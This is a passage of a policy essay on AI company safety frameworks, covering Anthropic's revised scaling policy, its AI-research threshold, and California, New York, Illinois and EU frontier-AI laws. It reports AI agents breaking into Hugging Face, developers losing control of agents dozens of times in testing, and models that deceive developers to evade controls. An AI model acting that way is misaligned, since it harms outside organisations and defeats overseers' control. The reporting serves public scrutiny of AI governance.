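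Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. It argued that if it paused while less careful companies carried on, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research, and those companies might take the lead. It also said that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build, citing a finding by the research organisation RAND that security strong enough to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states was "currently not possible".

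The thresholds also turned out to be far more ambiguous than Anthropic expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but uncertain results persuaded hardly anyone.

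The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. This is a problem for any government that relies on companies to report on themselves. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had said that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not cross the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, which counts in its favour. Nothing suggests that it hid a crossing, but an outsider would have struggled to tell if it had.

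Version 3.0 replaced this threshold with a higher one. It also dropped the requirement to make the detailed case and instead recommended that the industry produce a "strong argument".

In exchange, Anthropic promised to be more open. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report that estimates the overall danger from its models and explains why it decided to go ahead with them. The reports also cover models that only its staff use, if Anthropic thinks they add significant risk. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic still promises unconditionally to keep at least ASL-3 protections on models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and to try to match a competitor whose safeguards work better at a similar cost.

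The early results from the roadmap are good, though Anthropic chose the goals and judged its own success. By April, it had launched its planned projects on ambitious new forms of security. Another goal was to build a method of finding ways past its weapons filters that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of outsiders competing for rewards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

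Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to see it more favourably. They reasoned that if Anthropic couldn't build the safeguards in time, it could pause and fall behind, leave the promise in place and then use the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last option because they thought honesty was better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow. They still worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would weaken their own policies without becoming more open. They also noted that a real pause would have been a much stronger warning than a Risk Report.

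This is a reasonable defence of Anthropic, but it should trouble any government that was counting on the promise. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, which is partly why losing the promise worried them less than it worried others. Anthropic didn't break its policy by rewriting it, since it had always reserved the right to make changes. It also made the change openly, but that openness doesn't give the public any way to hold the company to its original promise.

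Anthropic has since revised the policy three more times. Version 3.1, in April 2026, clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of the company's financial interests, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May and was the latest on Anthropic's list that July, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

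### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market launch that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

Anthropic can meet this threshold in two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company says is not close. The second is to "observe or expect" that its models are improving twice as fast as they otherwise would. AI, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of this speedup, and the pace must seem likely to accelerate further. Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models,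 not on anything it had observed in current ones.

Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold had been a close call for months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of less than two. METR then reviewed the evidence, including a private version of the report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private report's figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

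Outsiders normally can't check this type of judgement, and METR could examine it only because Anthropic gave it access. Anthropic could also redact non-public information from METR's review, although METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. The material METR could not share included forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a fair concern. But its November decision rested on expectations about future models, so the public can't properly assess that decision.

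Anthropic deserves some credit for declaring the threshold met before it had conclusive evidence, which the old policy would have discouraged. However, the declaration also has much lighter consequences under the new policy. Anthropic must pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap, such as keeping central records of all its critical AI development and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models, but it has no duty to pause if its safeguards fall short. Williams and Freund note that the old policy used much the same definition for the higher of its two research thresholds. Anthropic therefore expects to reach a level that it once placed at the top of its scale for research.

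Anthropic did, however, delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment, Dario Amodei announced on 30 November. He said no specific incident or concern had prompted the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. More than 100 staff are moving to safety work, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

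In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's steps as voluntary and as a first move towards the legislation he wants. The steps are real sacrifices if he is right that six weeks is "very substantial" in such a close race. Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16 per cent on the day of the announcement, so investors did not seem to punish the company for them.

Amodei also promised that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making future models more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström found this hopelessly inadequate. His blog post *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says that Amodei is offering to slow down to 85.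 Häggström optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from extremely powerful AI, in which case the waiting periods would add only 12 weeks in total.

Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop developing AI. Amodei considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He has also said the company will extend the current delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

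## What laws built on the policies require

Amodei calls Anthropic's delay a first move towards legislation. California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws that make the largest AI companies write safety frameworks and follow them, and the European Union asks much the same of companies that sign its code of practice. These rules are the best evidence so far on whether endorsing frameworks leads to binding law or replaces it.

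California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety and barred them from releasing any that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The state laws that followed require companies to publish a framework and follow it, but don't set a level of safety that models must meet.

According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), Newsom objected that SB 1047 applied strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. He was criticizing the bill's design, not arguing that voluntary policies had made a law unnecessary, so the veto is weak evidence that endorsing those policies reduced the pressure to legislate. He also told a working group to recommend something better, and its report became the basis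 of SB 53, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

The frameworks clearly influenced SB 53. In its findings, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) describes frameworks as an "industry best practice" that the major developers had already established voluntarily, but adds that not every developer reported enough to protect the public. This is roughly the path METR hoped for in 2023, except that SB 53 mostly leaves the standards to the companies. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that tech industry lobbying weakened the bill.

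### Four sets of rules

New York's experience is less encouraging, because a law built on company frameworks replaced a stricter one. The legislature passed the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill was not specific enough and negotiated amendments that brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments removed the ban. They also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute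 Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version also lacks the outside audits required in earlier drafts.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, borrows heavily from the California and New York laws but also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

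The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The code's safety and security chapter applies to models that the Act treats as posing "systemic risk".

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (Code of Practice and AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Frontier developers; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Large frontier developers, much as in California | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations; the Code binds only signatories |
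| Who sets the thresholds | The company | The company | The company | The company, for risks that include four named in the Code |
| Must the company follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | Yes, if it has signed the Code |
| Outside audit | No | No | Yes, every year from 2028 | Outside evaluators must usually test the model, but there is no yearly compliance audit |
| Power to block a model | No | No | No | Yes, the European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it |
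| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

The Code's four named risks are loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A signatory promises to go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. This is very close to the Seoul pledge, except that a regulator can now question that judgement.

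New York could also make its requirements stricter. The State Senate's amending text creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, and the department can both write and enforce rules.

### What legal force adds

SB 53 lets the Attorney General sue a company that breaks its framework, whereas previously the company risked embarrassment. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects safety staff who report dangers or violations. It applies to all large developers, including any that do not want a framework.

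A company still has a lot of freedom over what it promises. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, but the company only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. One subject is using outsiders to assess risks, and a company could presumably comply by explaining that it rarely does so. It can also rewrite the framework whenever it likes, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause would have been lawful under this rule, since Anthropic published its reasons.

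California's fines are small for the companies that must follow the framework duties. Those duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. A company with $20 billion in revenue would pay up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $600 million in the EU. California could allege many violations at once, but the statute has no rule for counting them.

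If the law requires a company to follow its own framework, precise promises, such as xAI's numerical limit on dishonesty, carry more legal risk than vague ones. A lawyer advising a company under SB 53 would probably tell it to avoid precise promises.

Anthropic meets its legal duties under SB 53 through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, while its RSP remains voluntary. It published the framework in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control.

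Critics read the split as a way to keep Anthropic's more ambitious promises out of the Attorney General's reach. Anthropic says the RSP sets out what it thinks best practice should be, which may go beyond the law or differ from it. Both explanations can be true. A company that could be fined for missing any of its aspirations would publish fewer of them, so the split may well have kept the RSP more ambitious than it would otherwise be. But it also means that the state can enforce the less ambitious document. The RSP is still subject to the law's ban on misleading statements, which covers anything Anthropic says about how it manages catastrophic risk. The state would have to prove that a statement was misleading, though, which is harder than showing that a company broke a rule, and the law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith.

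Illinois's audits should make it harder for companies to break their promises unnoticed. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. But an auditor who checks compliance would still approve the hypothetical company with the 99 per cent filter, even if the remaining risk was intolerable.

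### Who should write the standards

The main argument for leaving safeguards to companies is that the technology changes quickly. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for starting with mandatory transparency because prescriptive rules can't keep up. California's legislators apparently had the same worry about one of the few technical numbers they fixed in SB 53, the 10²⁶ operations that define a frontier model. The law requires a state department to review that definition every year from 2027. If a simple measure of training compute needs yearly review, a list of required tests and filters would need it even more.

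A law could let AI companies choose their own safeguards while an outside body decides how much risk to the public is acceptable, as the US nuclear regulator does for reactors. That body would struggle to measure the risks, but the companies struggle with this too, and they have a financial interest in the result.

California took a small step in this direction in September 2026. SB 813 sets criteria for recognising independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors by 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. The two laws mainly regulate who may carry out audits, not which companies must undergo them. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both, saying that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. The objection has some merit,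 but waiting for those standards leaves the companies' own frameworks as the default.

SB 53 already requires companies to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". At present, the industry is best placed to supply them. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes reports on what a framework should contain, how members set thresholds and how they test for dangerous capabilities. These reports make frameworks easier to compare, which is useful, but they also mean the companies can help define the consensus that the law requires them to consider.

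### Where the companies stand

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it. It had been much less supportive of SB 1047. It asked legislators to remove the state's power to act before any harm occurred, and later concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Anthropic does support regulation, but it has given its strongest support to the law that most resembles its own policy.

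Google and Meta both opposed SB 1047. Google signed the European Code but warned that European rules could slow AI down. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta still has to obey the Act, so by refusing it lost only the easiest way to show that it complies.

OpenAI has changed position the most. It lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, and in a letter to Newsom it proposed that California treat companies as compliant if they signed the European Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Critics of endorsement had feared that a company would use a voluntary commitment in this way, as a reason to escape a legal one. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recalls in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* that the letter also warned that small companies often couldn't afford to comply.

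On 21 August 2026, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require companies to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as a model breaching another organization's security and reaching confidential data. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI had already backed the New York and Illinois laws, and in September it supported the two audit laws and called for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements.

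Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, gave Quiroz-Gutierrez a less flattering explanation, that the extra costs could form a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he thought the protections might be necessary anyway. Nathan Calvin, who has followed OpenAI's dealings with the bill, found OpenAI's claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. But he welcomed the request, because policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before release.

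OpenAI had also just taken on some of the burdens it wanted to impose on others. That August, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, it said its upcoming Astra model had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger controls. This is better evidence of a framework constraining a company than a general training pause.

California's legislature apparently did not adopt the amendment before its session ended, ten days after OpenAI's request. In September, Newsom instead ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes this as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed.

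### Enforcement so far

California doesn't appear to have collected any penalty under SB 53. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex broke the law. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, and there is no public sign that he has done so over that release.

According to Politico reporting cited by The Next Web, the law didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, even though hundreds of its agents had attacked another company. The law is meant to give early warning of disasters, but it counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A lawyer might try another category, for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but would have to show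 that the deception had materially increased catastrophic risk.

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the break-in anyway. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition law and a public-nuisance provision, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still have a part in the case, since the unfair-competition law covers "unlawful" business practices and so lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes. But the complaint opens with allegations that don't depend on SB 53, namely that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its precautions and failed to follow its own internal policies.

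Attorney General Rob Bonta says OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days after it happened, and later admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If he is right, the state learned much less from the company than SB 53's supporters would have hoped.

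OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He added that the company takes misalignment seriously and will keep working with Bonta's office. The court has not yet tested the claims.

Four days earlier, several nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair-competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks an injunction, not damages. The first major cases over loss of control thus appear to rest on general laws that long predate safety frameworks. Public safety promises may still matter in these cases, because a company that has made none is harder to accuse of misleading people about its precautions.

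### Federal pre-emption

Congress could pre-empt all three state laws, which means displacing them with a federal law on the same subject. SB 53 already has a provision for this, and it also lets companies meet its incident-reporting duties by following a designated federal standard that is at least as strict.

President Trump can't override state laws by executive order, but he has tried to discourage them. His order of 11 December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considers unduly burdensome. In return it offered federal protections in areas such as child safety, but opposed creating a new AI regulator. For frontier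 safety, the proposal would replace enforceable frameworks with very little.

OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, has called for a national law with mandatory safety standards and a built-in way to pause development. He expects the best chance for it to come when a new Congress arrives in early 2027. Until then, OpenAI is pursuing what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that eventually become the national standard. Barmann reports that a comprehensive bill, supported by OpenAI and Anthropic, was still before Congress in mid-November 2026. But at the end of September, leading AI executives had met Trump and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation over government oversight, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

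State laws on frontier models are quite uniform, since New York amended its law to match California's and Illinois copied much of both. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have effectively created a national standard. The usual argument for federal pre-emption, that companies can't follow fifty different laws, is therefore weaker for frontier models, even though Levi and colleagues call the state laws an emerging patchwork. To justify pre-empting those laws, a federal law would have to offer more than consistency, such as the outside audits that only Illinois requires or a power to block dangerous models.

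### China's mixture of pledges and rules

Chinese companies have made voluntary promises too. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, and in December 2024 seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China. The Chinese commitments include testing models, protecting data and being more transparent, but nothing like Anthropic's original promise to stop at a threshold.

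China already had state rules before these pledges. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Chinese officials can therefore block a public release in advance, which no American state can do under its frontier law, but they have used that power mainly to control the content models produce. The government also publishes a safety governance framework that discusses weapons and loss of control, but it is only guidance.
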